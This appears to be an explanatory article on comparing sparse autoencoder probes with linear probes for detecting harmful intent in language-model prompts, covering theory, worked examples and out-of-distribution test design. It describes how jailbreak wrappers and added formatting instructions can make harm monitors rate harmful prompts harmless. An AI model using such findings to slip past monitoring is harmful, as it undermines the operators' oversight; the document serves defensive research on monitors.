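# Out-of-distribution probing as a test of sparse autoencoders against linear probes for detecting harmful intent

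## What do linear probes and sparse autoencoders read from a model?

Out-of-distribution probing compares tools that extract information from inside a neural network. Its best-known use compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at detecting whether a user is asking a large language model for something harmful. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal numbers, using prompts labelled harmful or harmless. An SAE is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite those numbers as a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept a person could name. They can also train a classifier on those entries, then check which classifier still works on prompts unlike its training examples.

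The comparison matters mostly as a test of SAEs. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check whether an SAE's dictionary is correct. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025, therefore looked for a practical task on which a good SAE should help.

### Activations and the residual stream

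A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the layer's activation at that token.

Probes usually read activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer adds its own output. Layers pass information to one another only through this sum, so an activation from the middle of the model holds much of what the earlier layers have computed about the token and the text before it. Each activation is a vector, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

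A single entry in a model's activations need not mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions, meaning particular mixtures of many entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) pairs this assumption with the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A linear probe searches for one direction that matches a given set of labels, while an SAE searches for a dictionary of directions without using labels.

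### The linear probe

A linear probe gives every entry of the activation h a weight and adds up the result:

s = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and s is the score. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. This is logistic regression. Researchers also call the probe a dense probe because it can use every entry of the activation.

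To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). The language model does not change. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the technique, notes that this training problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

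A prompt has many tokens, so a probe's designer has to choose which tokens' activations to use and how to combine them. Common choices are the last token of the user's message, an average over all tokens, and max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The probe adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Google's Gemini. More elaborate probes carry information from one token to the next. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) plot the harm score from such a probe over the course of one harmful request. The score starts near zero and climbs until it crosses the alert threshold.

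An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted from the model, but not that the model depends on it to produce an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises this caution about probing in general.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE starts from the same activation h and works in two steps. The encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

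The vector z is much longer than h. Each of its entries is a latent, one item in the SAE's dictionary. Before the function σ (not the logistic function above) is applied, a latent is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, like the score of a linear probe. An SAE is in this sense a large collection of linear detectors that nobody specified in advance. The function σ then sets most latents to zero. The JumpReLU version, which Google DeepMind uses, sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for it. The TopK version keeps only the K largest latents.

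The decoder goes the other way. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's value. The result ĥ is the reconstruction, an approximate copy of the original activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the copy, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, and λ sets the price of each one. No labels enter at any point. If any given token involves only a few concepts out of a great many, then a cheap way to copy activations is to reserve one latent for each concept that keeps recurring, and this is where the hope of one latent per concept comes from.

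SAE latents sometimes match recognizable concepts closely. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents (which they call features) on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. One latent in the largest SAE responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks. But the reconstructions, which accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, lost some information, and a classifier that sees only the latents may lack it.

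In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe that SAEs are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately with few active latents, not to recover the model's concepts. For this reason, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use "latent" for what an SAE has learned and "feature" for the concepts that the model supposedly has. Their more than 400 SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents, cover Google's Gemma 2 models and were the starting point for the DeepMind experiment. They note that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality.

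An SAE is trained without labels, so using one to detect harm requires labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) encode the labelled training prompts, compute each latent's average over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and keep the k latents whose two averages differ most. They then fit a logistic regression on those latents alone, which gives an SAE probe, or more precisely a k-sparse probe. They use k = 16 when they want a classifier that a person can inspect, and k = 128 when they want accuracy.

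### Harmful intent is not refusal

Smith and colleagues label a prompt harmful when the user asks the model to do something harmful or to enable harm, whether or not the model refuses. This matters for jailbreaks, which are wording that a user adds to a request to get an answer the model would normally refuse, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. A successful jailbreak changes the model's behaviour but not the request, so the label stays "harmful". A classifier that had only learned to predict refusals would miss these prompts, which an operator needs it to catch because the model doesn't refuse them.

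Refusal is also a poor guide to harmful intent because models sometimes refuse safe prompts. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them.

There is decent evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted tended to lie near harmful requests it had refused. At the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, the accepted harmful requests lay near the accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also shifted the activations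 of a harmless instruction and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

So the choice of token partly determines whether a probe picks up harm or refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the harm and refusal directions are separable, but finds that some jailbreaks also weaken the harmfulness signal in the prompt.

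### Two prompts, two classifiers

Röttger and colleagues pair many of their safe prompts with unsafe versions that differ by a minimal edit. One pair is "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, and "kill a person". Any classifier that relies on the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike.

In a made-up example with only three entries per activation, the person prompt gives (1.0, 2.0, −1.0) and the Python process prompt gives (1.5, −0.5, 1.0). Suppose a trained linear probe has weights (0.4, 0.9, −0.6) and constant −1.0. The person prompt scores 0.4 + 1.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.8, a probability of 0.86. The Python prompt scores 0.6 − 0.45 − 0.6 − 1.0 = −1.45, a probability of 0.19. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both prompts correctly, but a human reader can't tell why from the three weights.

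Now suppose an SAE turns the same activations into these latents, all others being zero:

| Latent | "kill a person" | "kill a Python process" |
|---|---|---|
| the word "kill" | 3 | 3 |
| violence against people | 4 | 0 |
| computer programming | 0 | 5 |

If this pair were the whole training set, the harmful and harmless prompts would differ by 0 on the latent for the word "kill", 4 on violence and 5 on programming. A 2-sparse probe would drop the first latent and keep the other two. With a weight of 1 on violence, −0.5 on programming and a constant of −1, it gives the person prompt a score of 3 and the Python prompt −3.5. A reader can see the reasons for each verdict, and can see that the one based on programming is suspect, because programming is harmless in this training set only by accident. A 1-sparse probe would be worse still, because it would keep only the programming latent, which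 has the largest difference.

### Scoring a classifier, and changing the test

Scoring a classifier at a fixed threshold gives results that depend on where the threshold is set. Most studies in this field report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3.1, 1.8 and 0.2, and two harmless ones score 0.9 and −2.0. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 0.2 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 4 from every score would leave it at 0.83, even though a threshold at zero would then catch none of the harmful prompts.

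The number also depends heavily on the test prompts. A fresh test example comes from the same source as the classifier's training data but was not used in training. For a probe trained on the pair above, a question about killing a Java process would be close to a fresh example. An out-of-distribution (OOD) example comes from a different source or has been changed in a different way, such as by a jailbreak that never occurred in training. For the same probe, a request for a program that steals passwords would be OOD. It activates the programming latent but leaves the violence latent at zero, since theft is not violence. The 2-sparse probe therefore scores it −3.5, the same as the Python process question, and does not flag it.

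A spurious correlation misled the probe. This is a pattern that predicts the label in the training source but not elsewhere. A linear probe's weights can track "about programming" just as easily, and it is harder to notice. Even mundane changes in the data can make probes less accurate. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

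In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a linear probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using a mix of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and benign text. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on fresh prompts from sources that were also in the training data. It fell to 0.912 in the out-of-distribution test, where Fomin withheld each source entirely from training and then tested on it. Only the out-of-distribution test leaves much room for one kind of classifier to beat another, because 0.997 is already close to a perfect score.

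## Why might an SAE probe generalise better than a linear probe?

Before running their experiment, Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built on a few SAE latents to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe. They did not expect it to outperform the linear probe on new prompts from the training sources, because a linear probe fits its direction to the labels, while an SAE is trained without labels.

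They start by dividing what a classifier can learn from its training prompts into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training set, as when several harmful prompts happen to mention a Tuesday. A spurious correlation also holds on fresh prompts from the same source, but not on prompts from other sources. In an early version of the DeepMind data, for example, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a question mark predicted harmlessness. True signal predicts harm in every source.

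More training data reduces the effect of noise, since a coincidental pattern in 50 prompts is unlikely to hold across 5,000. It does not remove spurious correlations if the added prompts come from the same source, because they contain the same correlations. So if two classifiers both score almost perfectly on new prompts from that source, a gap between them out of distribution has to come from their inductive biases, meaning the patterns each one favours when several fit the training data about equally well.

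### The argument for using only a few latents

A dense linear probe can add up many faint cues, such as small differences in length, tone and formatting, until together they outweigh the true signal. A probe limited to a handful of SAE latents cannot combine so many cues. If a few of the SAE's latents represent the concepts that make a prompt harmful, they should be the best predictors available, and the probe should pick them.

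In a made-up example, latent T fires on 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whatever their source. Another 100 latents each fire on 60% of harmful and 40% of harmless prompts from the training source, but on half of each elsewhere. All the latents fire independently within each class. With plenty of training data, a logistic regression on all 101 latents gets an AUROC above 0.99 on new prompts from the training source but only about 0.73 OOD, because the 100 latents other than T add only noise to its scores there. A 1-sparse probe uses only T, the latent whose average differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, and gets 0.90 in both tests.

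Kantamneni and colleagues similarly hypothesised that concept-level latents would give probes a useful inductive bias in difficult conditions, including when the kind of prompt changes.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a formal version of the argument. Suppose the true rule depends on at most k of n features, and a learner considers only rules that use at most k. The number of training examples the learner needs is roughly

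(d + k log n)/ε,

where ε is the error it will tolerate and d measures how flexible the rules are once the k features are fixed. With high probability, any such rule that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε, even on a new distribution. The condition is that the features used by the true rule and by the learned rule keep their joint distribution. All other features may change arbitrarily. The search for the right features is cheap, too: going from a dictionary of 16,000 latents to one of a million raises k log n by only a little over 40%.

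The condition has to cover the learned rule as well as the true one. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 0 throughout training. A rule that is right when this feature is 0 and wrong when it is 1 fits the training data perfectly but fails on every test example where the feature is 1.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that counts directions instead of features. A linear probe's output depends on a single direction, so it gets the same kind of guarantee, provided the activations keep their distribution along that direction and the directions that the true rule uses. However, the number of examples needed now grows with the number of entries in the activation. In these theorems, the advantage of using a few latents is therefore mostly that the probe needs less training data, which protects against noise. Neither kind of probe has a guarantee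 once it relies on a cue that changes.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for SAE probes depends on harmful intent being a simple function of a few latents. Smith and colleagues had pictured it as a short logical expression made up of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, along with signs of an attempted jailbreak. But harmful requests vary widely. A request for a program that steals passwords has little in common with a request for help in stalking someone, and a probe with five latents may have none that covers one of these requests, whereas a dense probe can spread its weights to cover both.

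The SAE must also have learned the relevant concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) points out that nobody can check this on a real model, so researchers have turned to synthetic data, where they know the true dictionary, and have found substantial failures to recover it. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built such data and found that many of the directions SAEs learned were badly wrong. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best few latents separately for each input barely helped, which implies that the errors came mostly from the dictionary. SAEs can also pick up shortcuts of their own. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that adding masking to SAE training made the latents less prone to spurious correlations.

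I would worry most about an assumption not yet listed, that the SAE's latents represent spurious cues less well than they represent the true signal.

SAE training doesn't favour latents for a prompt's purpose over latents for its format, because both shape the activations. In preliminary work from October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts about bioweapons. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the linear probe trained on raw activations rated almost all of the modified prompts harmless, because both relied on this cue.

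Even if an SAE met all these conditions, a probe trained on it might not generalise much better than a linear probe. In an exchange on X about the DeepMind work, Sam Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalise substantially better than dense ones even if SAEs decomposed activations perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues also allow that a model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues wrote afterwards that they were no longer sure what an optimal SAE should achieve.

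### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so it cannot add information about the prompt. It can lose some, and a little algebra shows where the loss falls. Write d_i for the decoder direction of latent i. Since the activation h is the reconstruction ĥ plus an error, the score of any linear probe splits into

w·h + b = Σ (w·d_i) z_i + w·(h − ĥ) + constant.

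Applying a linear probe's weights w to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ gives a linear classifier on the latents, with weight w·d_i on latent i, where d_i is that latent's decoder direction. An SAE probe that can use every latent can therefore reproduce the linear probe's score except for w·(h − ĥ), the part that comes from the error in reconstructing the activation h. A k-sparse probe can use only k latents, so it also loses the other latents' contributions to the score.

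The size of the error term does not determine how much it matters for detecting harmful intent. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents, yet preserve different linear readouts. On the small language model GPT-2, he changed the SAE's training objective to protect such readouts and reduced their average distortion by about 11%, with no loss in reconstruction quality. On another model, the change did not improve probes restricted to a few latents, so keeping information in the reconstruction does not necessarily concentrate it in a few latents.

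Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents or on the raw activations. This shows that the error contains information about the label, but not that the latents lack it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that their sparsity penalty shrank the latents' values, leaving a weak signal for each concept in the error.

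An SAE probe can compute some functions that a linear probe can't, even though each latent is almost a linear function of h. But an SAE probe that applies a fixed threshold to a single latent has almost no such advantage, because a linear probe with the same weights and a suitable constant gives the same verdicts.

A probe on two SAE latents can produce scores that no linear probe on the original activation can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero. For an activation with a single entry h, such an encoder could have two latents, max(h − 1, 0) and max(−h − 1, 0). A probe that adds them and subtracts 1 gives a score of 1 at h = 3 and at h = −3, but −1 at h = 0. A linear probe on h can't match these scores because its score at 0 is always the average of its scores at 3 and −3.

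This non-linearity could be an advantage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that under superposition, where there are more concepts than entries in the activation vector, a boundary that is linear in the concepts can become curved in the activations. A linear probe may fit the combinations of concepts in its training data and then fail on new ones. They estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical model has around 4,000. However, a harm probe needs only one concept, which the model may represent more cleanly than most. In their synthetic tests, the slower search procedure reached an OOD accuracy of about 0.97 when they gave it the true dictionary. An SAE has to learn its dictionary, so it may not do as well.

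### When the best-looking latent is the wrong one

Sparsity helped in the earlier example because each spurious cue was weak. This example replaces the 100 weak cues with one strong one, a latent S that tracks a formatting quirk. In training, S fires on 98% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, but OOD it fires on 50% of each. T still fires on 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, both in training and OOD. The two latents are independent within each class, and each is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

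The averages differ by 0.80 for T and by 0.96 for S, so a 1-sparse probe selects S. Given enough data, a logistic regression on both latents learns weights equal to their log odds ratios, which are log(9 × 9) ≈ 4.4 for T and log(49 × 49) ≈ 7.8 for S, with a constant of about −6.1.

| Classifier | AUROC on fresh prompts | AUROC out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| S alone, picked by difference in averages | 0.98 | 0.50 |
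| Logistic regression on T and S | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| T alone, picked by a person | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The regression beats S alone out of distribution because T still helps it rank prompts, but its classifications are no more accurate. A prompt that activates only S scores about 1.7 and one that activates only T scores about −1.7, so with a threshold at zero the classification always follows S and is right half the time. A dense linear probe would perform similarly if it could read both cues from the activations. Here, forcing the classifier to be sparse made it worse because doing so removed the true signal and kept the spurious one.

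The same thing can happen outside language models. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses images of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not in the test. It tests a neural network that selects a small set of input features. The ordinary version of the network selects features mainly by how well they predict the training labels, so it can keep those that depend on colour. A version that also penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input did better OOD with almost the same number of features.

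Dense probes have their own harmful bias, towards directions along which activations vary widely. The usual training penalises large weights, and such a direction needs only a small weight to affect the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this bias steers probes towards features that may be spurious. In their synthetic test, a large-scale spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% OOD, and an ordinary probe relied on it heavily. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, brought OOD accuracy close to perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. Whitening needs no SAE, but it worked in this test because the true feature was the better predictor and the probe had underused it. It would not fix the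 classifier on T and S, because S predicts the training labels better than T does.

Choosing T requires knowledge that the training prompts do not contain. Someone who reads the text that activates each latent, and knows that formatting is unrelated to harm, can discard S and accept a lower score on fresh prompts to get 0.90 everywhere. The training labels alone give an automatic rule no basis for discarding S.

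## How is a fair out-of-distribution comparison set up?

An OOD test can reveal that a cue such as the latent S is spurious only if it includes prompts where the cue no longer tracks harm, so the test's designer has to choose which patterns to break. That choice can favour either the linear probe or the SAE probe, as can several choices about layers, pooling and tuning.

### Choosing the shift

The most direct way to test a harm detector is to train it on some jailbreaks and test it on others. The detector then can't rely on the wording of a particular jailbreak, but if the requests inside the jailbreaks still come from the training source, it can rely on their topics and style. Holding out whole datasets changes the topics and style too. Smith and colleagues held out both jailbreaks and datasets at once, which makes the test harder but leaves no way to tell which change caused a drop in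 performance.

Researchers can also alter the prompts and keep the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the test prompts for three of their tasks, and for three others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Because real harmful prompts are scarce, researchers may want to train on synthetic prompts and test on real ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to write extra spam messages for training a spam detector. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated text.

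A subtler shift keeps the same concepts but combines them in new ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues train on examples that pair concept 1 with 2 or concept 2 with 3, then test on examples that pair 1 with 3. For harm detection, the training set might contain harmless role-play and plain requests for poisons, while the test set contains requests for poisons inside a role-play.

The kind of change made to a prompt also affects how much an SAE's latents change. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and ran them through 27 SAEs. In all 27, adding context or a formatting wrapper changed the latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did. Most jailbreaks are wrappers, so they probably change an SAE probe's inputs a lot. This is a reason to test both kinds of change, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks put SAE probes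 at a disadvantage compared with linear probes, because Mei and Ma didn't measure raw activations.

A single held-out dataset may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation reduces this problem by giving every dataset a turn. Given datasets D_1, …, D_K, researchers train a classifier f_(−i) on all of them except D_i, and compute

LODO_i = M(f_(−i), D_i)

for each i from 1 to K, where M is a metric such as accuracy or AUROC. They can then average the K results.

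AUROC requires both harmful and harmless prompts, but many datasets contain only one kind. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's LODO test, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. For these, a study can report accuracy at a fixed threshold, or pool the held-out scores from all datasets and compute one AUROC. But pooling ranks harmful prompts scored by one classifier against harmless prompts scored by another, so the pooled AUROC can fall just because one of the K classifiers gives higher scores overall.

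LODO is also too lenient when two datasets resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, and accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45% when Fomin withheld the whole category instead of one dataset at a time. A held-out prompt may also have an exact copy in the training set. Fomin's audit found that about a tenth of the prompts, all of them benign, were duplicates across datasets. Similarly, if the plain version of a request is in the training set, its jailbroken version should not be in the test set.

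### Adding prompts that look like the other class

If every harmful test prompt mentions bombs and every harmless one mentions recipes, a keyword list will separate them. A good test therefore includes hard positives, which are harmful prompts that look harmless, and hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look harmful. In one hard negative that Kramár and colleagues used, the user asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software vulnerability. A student might ask this question, even though it uses the vocabulary of an attack.

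Jailbreaks turn ordinary harmful requests into hard positives, but they can introduce a new shortcut. If researchers add jailbreak wording only to harmful prompts, a classifier can succeed by detecting jailbreaks in general, even on jailbreaks it has never seen. Wrapping harmless requests in the same jailbreaks removes this shortcut.

Formatting can leak the label too. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the AdvBench requests all end with a full stop, while the instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless prompts, typically do not. A classifier that used only the final character would have separated the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation from the end of every prompt. Such a shortcut is especially misleading when the training and test data share it, because a classifier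 that relies on it will also score well on the OOD test.

A text-only classifier, with no access to the model, helps show how hard a test is. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained one on short sequences of characters and compared it with linear probes on four models. On held-out types of prompt from XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.73 and the probes' were between 0.88 and 0.93. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful, the probes' lead ranged from 0.20 down to 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of those harmless prompts. If a text classifier does nearly as well as both a sparse autoencoder probe and a linear probe, the test provides little evidence about what either probe detects in the activations.

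### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The best layer and token position for a linear probe may not be the best for an SAE probe, so each method should get its own choice of both. Fomin's classifier caught 43% of HarmBench prompts when it read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the last token of the whole input, but the later position was much worse on a set of malicious emails. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer separately for each pooling rule. This seems sensible, because two of the rules gave harm directions 73° apart even at the same layer.

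A linear probe can read activations anywhere in the model without extra work, but an SAE probe can read only where someone has trained an SAE, so in practice the two often can't be compared at the linear probe's best location. Fomin's main linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B read layer 31, but the deepest available SAE was for layer 27. The linear probe was about equally accurate at the two layers, so the mismatch probably made little difference there. The part of the layer also matters. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that on chemistry prompts, probes reading the outputs of the model's attention and MLP blocks scored 7% to 12% higher, on a log-scaled version of AUROC, than probes reading the residual stream.

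Using one layer for everything can also be unfair to SAEs. At a layer where the model doesn't represent the concept cleanly, a linear probe can still combine many weakly related directions, but a k-sparse probe can't. A reader raised this objection in response to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash and Josh, who led the work on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The reply was that the point is right in principle but probably doesn't make much difference.

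Researchers have to make all of these choices without looking at the test scores. Suppose a researcher tries 20 SAE probes that all have a true AUROC of 0.950, and sampling error moves each measured score by about 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.969 on average, although it is no better than the others. Subhash and Josh describe being misled this way. When they took the best test score, SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but when they chose by validation score, they could not reliably tell which method would do better.

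Validation data from the training source has a weakness of its own, which is that it can't reveal which layer copes best with a shift. Often every layer scores close to 1.0 on it. There are three reasonable ways round this:

- Use a validation set that differs from both the training and the test set, as Kramár and colleagues did.
- Repeat the holding-out inside the training data. Tsatsos withheld one of eight groups of prompts for testing, then chose the layer by withholding each of the other seven in turn.
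- Fix the configuration in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in their tests with shifted prompts, because their validation prompts did not represent the shift.

To compare models, Fomin chose the layer and token position using the LODO score. This probably makes the reported LODO scores a little too high.

### Choosing the SAE and the form of probe

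"An SAE probe" can mean several classifiers, and they answer different questions.

| Classifier | Input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | The latent that best separates the training prompts | Whether the SAE has a latent for harmful intent itself |
| k latents | A small selection of latents | Whether a few of the SAE's concepts add up to harmful intent |
| All latents | The whole dictionary | Whether the latents together retain the information |
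| Linear probe on the reconstruction | The SAE's copy ĥ of the activation | Whether the copy retains the information, whatever the latents mean |

The reconstruction probe is the cleanest comparison with an ordinary linear probe, because both have the same number of inputs and differ only in whether the activation has passed through the SAE. If the reconstruction probe does worse, the SAE has lost or distorted something useful. If it does as well but the k-sparse probe does worse, the information survived but is spread over many latents. A poor result for the probe on all latents is harder to interpret, because the SAE may have lost information or the probe may have overfitted to the larger number of inputs. Fomin's SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 latents, while the raw activation has 4,096 entries.

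A k-sparse probe depends on how its latents are selected. Picking those with the largest difference in averages favours latents that take large values. For example, a latent that averages 50 on harmful prompts and 45 on harmless ones ranks above one that is always 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, even if the first varies widely within both groups. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out this flaw and suggest dividing by each latent's average value. Because the method scores each latent separately, it may also select several that carry the same information.

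L1 regression chooses the latents jointly. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w_i|,

where w_i is the weight on latent i. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and raising λ leaves fewer latents in use. Smith and colleagues adjusted λ until about k latents remained, then retrained on those without the penalty, since the penalty also shrinks the weights that survive. Like the usual penalty on dense probes, L1 favours inputs with large values, so it works best after rescaling the latents to a common spread.

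A person or another model can also prune latents that look spurious. This is a fair use of an SAE's interpretability as long as whoever prunes them doesn't know how the test set differs from the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues tried pruning to diagnose failures. They had a model rank the latents and told it what shift to expect. A result obtained this way shows what pruning could achieve with advance knowledge of the shift, and shouldn't count in the SAE probe's favor.

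The SAE itself needs checking before any of this, because the usual quality score, the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, can be badly misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in some models a few extremely large activation values put nearly all the variance along one direction. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the signal for harmful intent lies mostly outside that direction, such an SAE could lose much of the signal despite a nearly perfect score.

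The SAE's training data can tilt the result in the other direction. Bricken and colleagues included extra biology text in the training data for some of their SAEs to get better biology latents, then tested those SAEs on biology prompts. This is a legitimate way to build a detector, but the result applies only to specialised SAEs.

### Giving the linear probe equal effort

Subhash and Josh report that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they put more work into the baseline. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, is a simple place to start. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty for latents and an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, for raw activations. The penalties can differ because L1 suits sparse inputs and L2 suits dense ones, but each probe should get the same number of attempts at tuning the penalty's strength on the same validation data.

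Max-pooling both SAE latents and raw activations across a prompt's tokens handicaps the linear probe, and this unfairness is the easiest to miss because both methods are treated the same way. Max-pooling makes sense for latents, because a latent for violence should count wherever in the prompt it fires. It makes much less sense for raw activations, whose individual entries need not mean anything.

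A better baseline learns which tokens to attend to. The attention probe of Kantamneni and colleagues has two lists of weights, q and v, and gives a prompt the score

s = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_r exp(q·h_r),

where h_t is the activation at token t. The weights v measure how harmful each token's activation looks, while q determines how much that token counts. The shares a_t add up to 1. This baseline removed much of the advantage that max-pooled SAE probes had appeared to have.

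No rule for pooling token scores is best for every prompt. If ten harmful tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, so a probe that averages over tokens misses the request, while one that takes the highest score catches it. But taking the highest score leads to false alarms on long harmless prompts, because with more tokens, one is more likely to cross the threshold by chance. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the comparison even by testing linear and SAE probes with the same four rules: the average, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted average.

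Both sides should also use the same kind of classifier. In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues allowed five kinds on raw activations, including small neural networks and decision trees, but only logistic regression on latents. That imbalance is reasonable for their question, which was whether SAEs add anything to the tools a practitioner already has. Testing whether latents are better inputs than raw activations requires the same classifier on both, and they used logistic regression for both in their tests with shifted prompts.

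### Measuring the uncertainty

A comparison has at least four sources of uncertainty: the test prompts, the training run, the SAE and the choice of datasets. Many reported intervals cover only the test prompts. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test prompts at random with replacement and measures how much the score varies. If the test set has 500 requests in five jailbreaks each, only 500 of its 2,500 prompts are independent, so the bootstrap should redraw each request together with all its variants, as Mei and Ma did. It should also compute the difference between the two classifiers' scores on each redraw, because the same prompts tend to be hard for both.

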